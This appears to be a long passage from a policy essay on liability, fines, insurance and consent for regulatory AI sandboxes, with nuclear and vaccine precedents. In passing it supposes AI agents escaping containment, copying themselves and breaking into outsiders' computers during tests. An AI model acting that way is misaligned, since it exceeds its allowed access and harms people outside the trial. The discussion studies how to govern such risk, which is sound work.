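Liability still has some effect in the catastrophic case. The company would spend $20 million on a precaution that halved the risk, because doing so would save it $25 million in expected damages. But because the company can pay only 5% of the possible loss, the threat of damages leads it to take only precautions that cost less than 5% of the harm they prevent. Many precautions that cost more than this would still be worth taking for society, but the company has no financial reason to pay for them.

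Waiving fines while keeping civil liability suits small harms better than catastrophic ones. Fines matter more when a firm would go bankrupt long before it had compensated its victims than when it could pay for all the damage it might cause.

The model includes only the company's financial motives. Executives may also fear prison or public disgrace, and most would be horrified to cause a disaster. Shavell suggests criminal liability for people whom the loss of their assets would not deter. These other motives remain when a regulator waives a fine, and they may be strong enough at many companies. But people who sincerely believe that their system is safe will not feel them, and competition can make $200 million seem like a lot to spend on a danger that has never materialised.

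### Supervision in place of the fine

Defenders of sandboxes can reply that, in return for relief, participants let supervisors watch the test, stop it, and learn things that may make later tests safer. A fine is only one way to make a company careful, and a regulator who is already supervising the test may not need it.

This reply is strongest where the relief is conditional. Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, a company that departs from its sandbox plan loses its exemption from fines, so if the plan requires an isolated site, the company has the same incentive to use one as it had outside the sandbox. The exemption does affect the incentive to take precautions that the plan leaves out. If the law imposed a general duty to manage risks, a regulator could fine a company outside a sandbox for failing to look for an obvious danger, but could not fine a participant that had followed its plan.

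The plan can replace the fine only if it contains nearly every precaution worth taking. That is difficult because the company usually knows more about its system than the authority does. The authority can reduce this problem by granting relief only if the company reports each new danger it finds and proposes a response. The company's knowledge would then go into the plan, and a company that kept quiet would lose its exemption.

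An authority that waived the fine unconditionally would need another threat, such as expulsion from the sandbox. Expulsion would deter a company only if the company lost enough by it. If expulsion delayed a product at a cost of $300 million, the supervisor would need at least a 58% chance of catching the missing precaution to make up the $175 million gap. A company that could run the same test in another country would lose much less, perhaps too little for even perfect inspection to deter it.

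Suspension is different because it can prevent the harm directly. In the example, the isolated site is worth its cost as long as the chance of catastrophe without it is above 0.04%. A supervisor would therefore have to prevent more than 60% of the possible catastrophes before the company could reasonably do without the site. Suppose warning signs appear before 80% of escapes, and the supervisor stops the test in time in 70% of those cases. That prevents 56% of the catastrophes, slightly less than needed. If the software can copy itself in seconds, the share of tests stopped in time could be close to zero.

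Skipping the precaution leaves society $300 million worse off on average. To justify a waiver, the information from the test would have to be worth more than that, and the regulator would have to be unable to get it with the fine in place. If the company would join the sandbox anyway, or if a test at an isolated site would produce as much information, then what the regulator would learn is no reason to waive fines or liability.

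The supervisor's need for information is a better argument for protecting honest records than for granting relief from liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that negligence law may discourage companies from investigating or documenting dangers, because the records could later help a plaintiff. They suggest that legislatures could require the investigation, treat it as evidence of care, or adopt strict liability for certain risks. Each option would give the supervisor better information and leave the company with a reason to act on it.

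Supervisors must also decide whether a test should happen at all, because a fine for skipping precautions, even if it works perfectly, only ensures that the company takes them. With the isolated site, the company expects to pay $225 million, of which $200 million is for the precaution and $25 million is for damages. Society's expected cost is $700 million, because it includes all of the remaining expected loss. If the test is worth $400 million to the company and nothing to anyone else, the company will run it and society will be $300 million worse off. Shavell argues that safety regulation in general has this problem, because a firm that obeys every rule still does not pay for the remaining risk and so has too great an incentive to engage in dangerous activities.

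An authority can correct this by refusing the test. To decide well which tests to refuse, it must compare the benefits to society with the full possible loss, including the part that the company could never pay. An authority that only asks whether the company has taken reasonable precautions will approve too many tests.

### Making the company pay before a catastrophe

Other remedies would make a company bear more of the expected loss. Insurance does this best in theory, because the premium reflects the whole risk and the company pays it in advance. Full cover for the agent at the isolated site would cost at least $500 million, so a company that valued the test at only $400 million would cancel it.

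Nobody sells a $1 trillion policy. Insurers usually limit their cover, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that some frontier AI risks may be impossible to insure because the danger is so uncertain and the possible harm unprecedented. A compulsory $100 billion policy on top of the company's own $50 billion would still triple the amount available to victims, but the precaution would save the company and its insurer only $75 million between them, far less than it costs. Governments have sometimes provided insurance pools and guarantees for other dangerous industries, which moves part of the risk to taxpayers.

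Another of Shavell's remedies is to admit only firms with enough assets. This would exclude judgment-proof start-ups, but also some firms whose activities are worthwhile. In his example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but its expected losses are only $100,000. A firm willing to pay that amount ought to be able to operate, even if it does not have millions. If the potential damage were $1 trillion, a strict asset test would exclude nearly every company. Courts can also make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, which is useful if a rich developer has moved a dangerous test into one with few assets.

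Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed using lawsuits over smaller accidents to deter uninsurable ones. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues for punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that showed it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would make the developer compensate the victim and also pay for the larger risk it had taken. Weil combines this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

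The dangerous agent example shows how his proposal could work. The company could not pay $950 billion of the loss, which at a 0.1% chance has an expected value of $950 million. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a near miss, in which the agent escapes but does only $10 million of damage before engineers contain it. If a court awarded punitive damages of $9.5 billion after each near miss, the company's expected punitive damages would also be $950 million. An isolated site that halved the chance of a near miss would save the company $475 million of this, in addition to the $25 million it already saved. The total of $500 million equals the fall in society's expected loss, so the company would build the site to save money.

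The most serious objection is that a catastrophe may come without such warnings. If near misses were as rare as the catastrophe itself, even an award that took all of the company's $50 billion would increase the benefit of the precaution by only $25 million, and the company would still skip it. Weil's approach is therefore most useful for dangers that often occur on a small scale, such as agents that break into other people's computers, and much less useful for a pathogen that a model helps to design once.

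Courts would also struggle to set the size of the award. A jury would have to estimate the chance of an event that had never happened, and if it chose 1% instead of 0.1%, the award would be ten times larger. An estimate that was too high could stop worthwhile research. Weil's defenders can fairly answer that regulators have to make similar guesses, and that ignoring the risk amounts to treating its probability as zero.

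American law is also an obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that made an honest mistake would not owe them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of $9.5 billion for a $10 million loss is 950 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Legislatures could remove the recklessness requirement, but they could not override the constitutional limits. Courts in much of Europe do not award punitive damages.

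Sandboxes would complicate the proposal further. A company that had followed a regulator-approved plan would be hard to portray as reckless. It would also hesitate to report a near miss that could cost it $9.5 billion, even though a supervisor most needs to hear about near misses. The punitive damages would therefore have to come with a penalty for concealment. Alternatively, the regulator could use the report to suspend the test or require a better site, without waiting for a court.

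### Relief from damages during a test

Some proposals would instead reduce a company's liability while it experiments. They appeal partly because of the common complaint, also reported in The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), that continued liability may keep developers out of the EU's sandboxes.

Jon Truby of Qatar University and his co-authors proposed combining relief with strict liability. The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* explains that developers would test their systems "without liability" under a regulator's supervision, and liability would arise only after successful testing. The proposal supplemented European plans for strict liability, which Truby and his co-authors feared would amount to a ban on developing AI whose workings are hard to inspect or test.

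Strict liability after a sandbox test gives a company a good reason to find faults before it releases a product, and the sandbox gives it a place to look for them. The combination could produce safer products than either would alone. It could also keep the fear of being bankrupted by a fault that nobody knew how to detect from deterring socially useful research.

During the test, however, the proposal removes the company's reason to protect anyone else. In the contained example, the company would owe nothing for misdirected payments, so spending $30,000 on the check would save it nothing. If the regulator had also waived the fine, the company would skip the check, and customers or outsiders would bear an expected loss of $100,000. The regulator could prevent this by requiring the check if it knew to do so, but in a test of new technology neither side knows all the dangers in advance.

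Postponing liability until after the test would be worse for catastrophic risk. Kierans and colleagues argue that the risks of frontier AI arise during development, since a system may escape or be stolen before it goes on sale. The test may therefore be the most dangerous moment. Truby and colleagues cite high satisfaction among firms in a British data-protection sandbox, but those firms were not testing anything that could kill thousands of people. Truby and colleagues also concede that their approach relies on examples from finance and may need more research before regulators apply it broadly to AI.

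For a contained test, it would be better to reverse the timing and combine strict liability with relief from fines during the trial. Victims would not have to prove which precautions were reasonable for a system that nobody yet understood, and the firm would benefit from every accident it prevented, including those no regulator had foreseen. If strict liability made a useful test too expensive, a public grant could pay part of the insurance premium, so that the public helped fund the research it wanted without reducing victims' compensation.

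*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) makes a more general economic case for reducing liability. Courts make mistakes, so even a careful firm may fear an unpredictable judgment and abandon a project that would benefit society. If a regulator gathers information beforehand and sets safety standards, compliance should sometimes reduce penalties and sometimes rule out damages claims. This is close to the best argument for a sandbox with full relief, since a sandbox lets a regulator study a firm before deciding what standard it should meet.

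The argument assumes that liability would make the firm pay too much. That may be true of a small medical trial that could greatly benefit patients but whose technology a jury might misunderstand. In the catastrophic example, the company bears only about 5% of the expected loss even if the court makes no mistakes, so reducing its liability would further weaken its incentive to prevent harm. The argument also assumes that regulators can tell in advance which firms are safe, but companies often enter sandboxes because regulators do not yet know.

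Van der Merwe and colleagues oppose a broad, unconditional liability shield for frontier developers. They are more open to a shield for companies that meet certain standards, but they warn that it would reduce the incentive to do more than those standards require. AI safety practices are still immature, so a standard that looked adequate when the legislature wrote it might be badly out of date two years later. Without a shield, a company that complied with the old standard could still be liable for ignoring a better precaution, much as the tugboat owner was for ignoring the radio.

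Kierans and colleagues see more promise in liability caps. They suggest a federal body could certify companies with rigorous safety practices and documentation, and a cap could encourage companies to seek certification, as a cap on nuclear liability has done for reactor operators in the United States. The judgment-proof problem limits this incentive. In the catastrophic example, the company expects to pay only $50 million in damages without the isolated site, so complete immunity is worth at most $50 million to it, and it would not spend $200 million on the site to get that immunity.

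The company might still make cheaper improvements in exchange for a cap. If certification required documentation costing $5 million and capped liability at $10 billion, the company would accept, because its expected damages would fall from $50 million to $10 million. But halving the risk would then save it only $5 million in expected damages instead of $25 million, so it would have less reason to take any precaution that certification did not require. After a catastrophe, the victims would share $10 billion rather than $50 billion. The exchange would be justified only if the documentation prevented enough harm to make up for the weaker incentive and the lower compensation.

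## Consent, irreversible harm and people outside the trial

A cap on damages passes the economic test if it prevents more harm than it leaves victims to bear. The test adds up gains and losses regardless of who agreed to them. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* raises the same problem for utilitarian weighing in general, which treats endangering yourself for some advantage as morally no different from endangering someone else for it.

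### The argument from consent

A borrower who joins the credit-scoring trial knows that the lender will use an unproven tool to assess her application. She may think this worthwhile because other lenders have turned her down, and she can withdraw. A passenger on a commercial spaceflight can also accept the danger in writing. But the companies that AI agents broke into during tests in 2026 had not agreed to the risks of those tests.

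The public's representatives can waive a fine, much as they can grant a tax break, but only the injured person, or someone she has authorised, may give up her claim for compensation. If the state encourages a firm to run a trial by barring compensation claims from people outside it, the state is giving away a right that belongs to those people.

Waiving a fine can still wrong people outside the trial if fear of the fine would have made the company more careful. They can therefore object both to being put at risk and to bearing any loss that results. The usual replies to the argument from consent justify imposing the risk much better than they justify leaving these people with the loss.

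### Everyday risks

Nobody could live without endangering other people a little. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights would violate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk explains why a strict answer fails. If every resident of a town had a right against any increase in her chance of dying, each could forbid everyone else to drive there. Steel (2026) adds in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that these vetoes can conflict. If he drives, he slightly endangers pedestrians, but staying in his apartment slightly increases the chance that his floor will collapse onto the neighbour below.

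A sandbox test cannot require the consent of everyone it might affect, just as drivers do not need permission from pedestrians. But everyday risks like driving are a poor precedent for liability relief, because drivers must still pay for injuries they negligently cause, and most countries require them to carry insurance for that purpose.

Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to keep a right against risk without prohibiting ordinary activities. One sets a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The other lets people infringe the right if they compensate those affected. He finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the right may not survive unless someone can say where the threshold lies. Nobody has done that convincingly for the most capable AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists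 as unsolved how to define acceptable risk in a way that is meaningfully tied to harm. Until that is settled, it is hard to justify removing compensation as well.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose view the encyclopedia entry summarises, would allow someone to impose a risk as part of a fair exchange that benefits the person exposed. For example, drivers endanger one another, and in return all of them may drive. A hospital clerk does not impose a similar risk on an AI developer whose experiments could shut down the hospital, so the developer would have to offer the clerk some other benefit.

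### A small chance for each person

Contractualists hold that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person. They do not let many small benefits outweigh one person's grave loss, but they disagree about whether to judge a risky policy before or after its results are known.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the dispute through an example by Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will probably die. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick takes the *ex ante* view and would choose the second vaccine, because it offers each child the better prospect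 in advance. On the *ex post* view, a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, which favours the first vaccine.

Frick's reasoning could make an extremely dangerous AI test look acceptable. If a test had a 0.1% chance of killing a million people, chosen at random from a billion, each person's chance of dying would be only one in a million, but the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths. The *ex ante* view compares complaints one at a time, so it could favour this test if the test were certain to save a single patient. That is hard to accept, which suggests that any sensible rule for catastrophic risk must count how many people are in danger.

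Rüger objects instead that the *ex ante* view gives too much weight to whether we know who the victim will be. Suppose we must choose whether a villain shoots a hostage in a weak glass box, killing her, or shoots at 25 hostages in stronger boxes, leaving them scarred with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If we can see who is in the weak box, contractualists will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 when the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 when he fires at the others, so the *ex ante* view favours letting her die. Rüger sees no reason why painting the boxes should change what we do. By the same reasoning, the victims of an AI accident should not lose protection because nobody could name them beforehand.

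The two views differ less over compensation. After an accident, an uncompensated victim has a far stronger complaint than taxpayers or shareholders who would each pay a little. Before an accident, every outsider is better off with a claim to compensation than without one, unless liability relief brings her a benefit she would not otherwise get.

A regulator who maximises expected benefit would consider only whether total gains exceed total losses. An objection in the encyclopedia entry is that this leaves no room for special caution about disasters. By expected deaths, a one-in-1,000 chance of killing one person is twice as bad as a one-in-100,000 chance of killing fifty, yet a reasonable person might prefer the risk of a single death. Defenders can answer that if society made this choice often enough, preferring the single-death risk would double the number of deaths. That answer is good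 for road safety, where risks recur so often that actual deaths come close to the expected number, but it is less convincing for a disaster that could happen only once.

### Consent through the legislature

Legislatures accept risks for their citizens whenever they permit an airport or a chemical plant. Steel argues that medical researchers in a democracy already have the community's permission if they obey the law, because voters can change the law through their representatives. Consulting the community may improve the research, but he thinks it is rarely needed for permission. Neuhaus, whom he quotes, disagrees about field trials that release genetically modified animals, and thinks communities should authorise what happens where they live.

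Steel's argument is persuasive for research under general rules that voters can debate. Sandbox relief exempts one firm from those rules, often through an agreement that few people know about before officials sign it. A legislature that creates a sandbox has authorised officials to grant relief, but it hasn't considered the particular danger. Its consent is more convincing if the statute specifies what harm officials may risk.

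State legislators also don't represent people outside the state whom a trial could harm. Utah's voters can tell their legislators what they think of a prescription pilot in Utah, but a computer worm from a Utah trial could disable a hospital in Kenya, whose patients can't vote in Utah.

Even when a project affects only a legislature's own citizens, the power to approve it doesn't determine who should pay for it. A government can build a road through a farm, but most constitutions require it to compensate the farmer. Legislatures sometimes cap damages, and courts often uphold the caps, but whether a cap is fair still depends on what people get in return for losing their claims.

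### Benefits to outsiders

Third parties may gain a good deal from innovation. Suppose that a test of AI-controlled water pumps would be worth €50 to each of a city's 100,000 households, or €5 million in all, but would carry a 1% chance of a flood that did €1 million of damage to each of 100 homes. The expected loss is €1 million, or €10 per household, so before the test every household has an expected net gain of €40.

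The city could collect €10 of each household's €50 benefit from the test to buy flood insurance at cost. Every household would still be €40 better off, and the owners of homes ruined by a flood would be paid. Telling those owners only that they had a €50 benefit would be an insult. The benefits that justify running the test also mean the city can afford to compensate the victims.

Tran (2025), in *Who Foots the Bill?*, proposes a state-backed fund for AI sandboxes, modelled on vaccine injury schemes, that would pay victims without proof of fault. She argues that a state that designs and supervises an experiment shares responsibility for it, and that opaque AI systems can make fault almost impossible to prove. The fund would operate alongside strict liability and spare small firms some of the burden. She also thinks it may be unjust to hold developers strictly liable for behaviour that nobody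 could foresee. That is a fair concern, but victims are even less able than developers to foresee such behaviour, and they have no control over the test.

A public fund would help most when the firm responsible is bankrupt or nobody can show which of several firms caused the damage. To keep firms careful, the state could charge them premiums based on risk and recover its payments from those that were negligent.

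### The value of keeping an option open

Irreversible harm is a reason to wait even for someone who is not especially afraid of disaster. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and separate work by Claude Henry the same year showed why. A government that preserves a wilderness can change its mind later, but once a developer has destroyed it, discovering that it was precious is no use. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. This value exists only if there is uncertainty and a chance to learn more.

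A regulator might face this choice over an AI agent that will need access to the internet. There is a 90% chance that the planned safeguards will hold. If they fail, the agent will do $800 million of damage that nobody can undo. A year of work on a sealed network would reveal which is true, but the delay would reduce the benefit of the test from $100 million to $80 million. (These figures are invented.)

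| | Test now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards would hold (90%) | Gain of $100 million | Test, for a gain of $80 million |
| Safeguards would fail (10%) | Loss of $800 million | Cancel, for no gain or loss |
| Expected result | Gain of $10 million | Gain of $72 million |

Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the regulator would approve the test today because its expected value is positive, but waiting a year is worth $62 million more. All the value of waiting comes from what the regulator would learn. If it learned nothing, a delayed test would have an expected loss of $8 million, and the regulator would cancel it.

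The answer changes if the harm is reversible. If engineers could repair all the damage for $100 million, testing now would be worth $80 million and would be better than waiting. In this example, the regulator should test now whenever the possible damage is below $180 million.

Liability relief would encourage the firm to go ahead with the kind of test that society should postpone. If the firm received all the benefits and paid for all the damage, waiting would be worth $72 million to it and testing now would be worth $10 million, so it would wait. If the state barred damages claims, testing now would be worth $90 million to the firm, and it would go ahead.

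Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the test might lead to a cure, patients could die during the extra year. In the example, though, delay would have to destroy about 89% of the benefit for testing now to be the better choice. For AI development as a whole, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) argues that pausing to learn early is not always best, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and lessons from today's models may lose value as models change. But postponing the research leaves people exposed to the earlier dangers.

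### Learning from mistakes

Sandboxes belong to a tradition of learning by trial and error. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), van de Poel traces this tradition to thinkers such as Karl Popper, who favoured small social experiments over sweeping change. Since nobody can predict all the effects of a new technology, van de Poel wants society to introduce it gradually, watch what happens and adjust. In an interview that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles quote, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn".

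Learning from mistakes in a sandbox works if somebody survives them and can correct them. According to *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, the idea of an experiment suggests that people can stop it, adjust it or withdraw from it. If a trial led to the release of a pathogen, nobody could recall it once it was spreading.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) sets out the economic case for sandboxes using a model in which a regulator may require a small test before deciding whether to allow a full release. The harm to outsiders is proportional to the number of users, μ. The chance that the test produces useful information is (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that would make this certain and α is less than 1. If κ is one million and α is 0.1, a test on 500 people has about a 47% chance of producing useful information but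 causes only 0.05% of the harm that a million users would.

That is a very good trade-off, and it resembles regulators' payment and credit trials. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves say that testing is valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible. The trade-off no longer holds for a self-copying program, because a smaller test does not reduce the harm.

### What medical research requires

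After the Nazi medical experiments, the Nuremberg Code made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) gives participants the right to withdraw without reprisal and requires prior approval from an independent ethics committee that includes at least one member of the general public. The committee can also suspend the research. Article 60 of the AI Act borrows from this tradition by requiring informed consent for real-world tests, and it also requires the system's decisions to be reversible.

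In medical research, consent to a risk doesn't release the researcher from responsibility for it. The Declaration of Helsinki requires compensation and treatment for participants harmed by the research. The EU's 2014 regulation on clinical trials requires member states to have insurance, guarantees or similar arrangements for compensating participants, suited to the risk. American federal rules are weaker on compensation and generally require only that participants in riskier studies be told whether it is available, but they forbid consent forms that waive claims for negligence. Since researchers can't ask even volunteers to waive these claims, it is hard to see why a regulator should waive them on behalf of people who never agreed to take part in a sandbox trial.

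Research ethics protects bystanders less than participants. The declaration's rules on consent and compensation cover participants, and Steel notes that American regulations neither limit the risk to other people nor require their consent. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* reports that some writers even question whether ethics committees should consider such risks. The declaration's rule for participants who cannot consent is a better guide to protecting bystanders. It allows researchers to include these participants only if the study is likely to benefit them personally or involves minimal risk and burden.

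Challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers, come closest to an AI test whose effects might escape. A report on proposed Zika trials, which Steel quotes, concluded that risks to third parties were reasonable only if researchers could reduce them to "near-zero", because bystanders generally could not know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. Researchers have reduced such risks by isolating volunteers while they are infectious. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* reports that they have also held malaria trials in cities without the mosquitoes that spread the disease. Where some risk remains, *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* suggests monitoring the local area and genetically testing any strain found there to see whether it came from the trial.

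### AI tests that could reach outsiders

Testing an AI system on a sealed computer network helps keep harm from reaching outsiders, much as running a trial of a mosquito-borne disease in a city without mosquitoes helps keep the infection from spreading. If a test could kill outsiders or do other irreparable harm, the authority should require containment that brings the risk close to zero, and someone independent of the developer should check it. The enrolled users' consent is irrelevant to that decision, as is a promise of compensation, which cannot make up for mass deaths.

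A near-zero standard for every kind of harm would be too strict. Steel points out that almost any clinical trial burdens outsiders, if only by making it harder to park. If a delivery robot scratches a car, its operator can pay for the repair, so insurance and an intact right to sue are enough for harms like that.

Many tests pose risks more serious than a scratched car but less serious than a pathogen. For example, an agent that books business travel needs some internet access and might damage other companies' records. The authority could first restrict the agent to copies of real websites, then let it reach a few companies that have agreed to take part. The agent's network traffic could carry an identifying mark so that outsiders could trace any damage to the test. An ethics committee with members from outside the industry could represent people who do not know about the test.

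The authority could still waive a fine for an unintended breach of the rules during such a test, provided the waiver did not weaken the containment. It should preserve the outsiders' claims and make sure there is money to pay them. If a failure could do irreparable harm, the test should wait until the developer can show that the agent will stay within the agreed systems.

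## How earlier laws limited liability for catastrophic accidents

Governments have decided before how much an industry should owe for a disaster it might cause. American law limits claims against nuclear power companies and vaccine makers, and it offers rocket operators federal help with paying very large claims. Congress passed each of these laws because companies could not get enough insurance or threatened to leave the market. The public received something in return, and we can judge its value from decades of claims.

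### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants because a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a fraction of the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large plants to buy $60 million of insurance, the most then available, and the government promised to cover the next $500 million. Victims together could claim no more than $560 million. In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool that the industry pays for.

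According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each reactor site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can bring the total, including the insurance, to about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that.

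If the damage is greater still, Congress must review the accident and take the action needed to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public", according to U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*. But the act sets aside no money for this, and Congress could decide to pay little.

In return for the cap, victims can claim more easily. The plant's owner takes on all the liability, so nobody has to find out whether the operator or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also waive most of its legal defences. But ordinary American property insurance excludes nuclear accidents, so a family that lost its house could not claim on its own policy. Payment could also be slow, because owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor into the pool each year, and it could take more than six years to fill.

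The largest claims so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, replaced lost wages for more than 600 people and families, and settled a class action for economic losses. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs out of the $140 million then available, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The private insurance therefore worked well in a fairly small disaster, but no accident has yet drawn on the industry pool.

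Price-Anderson has different rules for the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities. The department can pay all of their liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, but it can fine them for safety violations, and their employees can face criminal penalties for deliberate ones. Article 57(12) of the AI Act instead waives fines and leaves the firm to pay damages. When the state pays the damages, fines are one of the few financial reasons a contractor has to be careful, so relieving a firm of both fines and damages would be reckless.

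### The subsidy and its effect on safety

A cap on liability is a subsidy, because without it a company would have to insure against larger losses or risk its own assets. Economists have struggled to estimate its size. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the cost of full cover from what insurers charged for the first $160 million and an official estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and at $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Ten years later, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in the method, which reduced the estimates to about a tenth of their original values.

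In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used engineers' estimates of accident frequency to calculate that full cover would add only $600,000 per reactor per year. Even if that figure was ten times too low, full cover would raise the cost of nuclear power by only about 1%. It is unclear how the office reached $600,000, though, because the accident it describes, which costs $500 billion and happens three times in 100 million years, averages only $15,000 a year.

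Heyes himself, in an article for the Cato Institute (2002), called both academic estimates unreliable. Both depended on someone at the insurance companies knowing the true risk and pricing it correctly, and he thought no one there did. His own highest estimate of the subsidy was 60 times his lowest.

Heyes also thought the cap gave operators less reason to prevent a catastrophe. Defenders of the cap can answer that a serious accident also destroys the operator's own plant, and that government inspectors stop operators from neglecting safety. Heyes was sceptical about the inspectors, and quoted testimony from a Canadian court case that a power company there had discretion over safety even under regulation and looked for ways to avoid spending more on it. None of this evidence measures whether the cap has caused more accidents.

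The industry pool gives an individual owner little reason to take more care. If a company with one reactor caused $15 billion of damage, it would pay about $158 million into the pool, roughly 1% of the total, and it would owe the same if a competitor had caused the accident. But sharing the bill gives every owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) describes how the institute got a utility's two top executives dismissed by telling the board and the regulator about warnings the executives had ignored.

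Insurers may also judge the danger better than the government does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites a 1981 study of premiums, which found that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later accident data supported the insurers' estimate. Trout now works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the comparison is a fair reply to Heyes. It doesn't establish the size of the subsidy, which depends on both how often reactors fail and how much the worst accident would cost.

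### Japan's unlimited liability

Japan did not cap liability. Its 1961 law made nuclear operators strictly liable for all the damage they caused, but required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security per site, worth about $1.5 billion in 2011. That March, an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi to melt down. The law contained an exception for extraordinary natural disasters, but the government did not apply it, so the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had to pay. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion, about 60 times the required security.

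TEPCO could not have paid that much on its own. Parliament created a public body that raised money through government bonds and passed it to TEPCO for compensation. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are repaying the money over decades, partly through electricity bills. In 2012, the state also put ¥1 trillion into the company and took control of it. Victims received far more than they would have from a bankrupt TEPCO, but only because the state, other nuclear operators and customers helped to pay.

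Price-Anderson would limit liability for a similar accident involving three reactors to $47.8 billion, a little over half of Fukushima's damage. Congress would then have to decide who paid the rest. Japanese victims had a stronger claim because TEPCO's liability was unlimited. The legislature had to decide only whether TEPCO needed help paying compensation, not whether the victims deserved it.

The threat of unlimited damages did not get TEPCO to protect its Fukushima Daiichi plant from a large tsunami. In 2008, its own calculations showed that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, but it asked for more study and had not built higher defences by 2011. This fits the judgment-proof problem, though managers may also have refused to believe the calculation. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found Japan's system of nuclear oversight encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable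 knowledge".

### Vaccine injuries

In the early 1980s, parents who believed that the whooping cough vaccine had injured their children sued its makers, and several companies stopped selling it. The American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* explains that Congress wanted to protect the vaccine supply and compensate people injured by vaccines. The programme it created in 1986 does not require claimants to prove fault.

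An injured person must apply to the programme before suing a manufacturer. An official table lists known injuries and how soon after vaccination they appear. If someone develops a listed injury within that time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. Awards come from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Compensation for pain and suffering cannot exceed $250,000, but the programme also pays for medical care and lost earnings. People who reject its decision can still sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

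By 2025, people had filed more than 28,000 claims, and about 12,000 had succeeded. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *American Innovation is at Risk*, part of a campaign to preserve the programme, puts total payments at over $5.2 billion, or roughly $430,000 per successful claim. The programme also covers people who caught polio from someone who had taken the live oral vaccine. This is a useful precedent for compensating third parties, because these people might never have agreed to any vaccine.

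Congress offered the public much less in the PREP Act of 2005, which covers emergencies such as pandemics. Once the health secretary issues a declaration, those who make, distribute or administer the listed vaccines, drugs, tests and devices are immune from almost all damages claims. The main exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Injured people can apply to a separate compensation programme, but they normally have only one year to apply and must produce strong scientific evidence. The programme does not pay for lawyers or for pain and suffering, and applicants cannot appeal to a court.

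People filed more than 13,000 claims with this programme over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and by mid-2025 it had paid only a few dozen. The success rates of the two programmes are not directly comparable, because officials had yet to decide many of the COVID claims and an unknown number had no merit. But under the PREP Act, someone with a genuine injury had much less help proving it and could not take the claim elsewhere if officials made a mistake.

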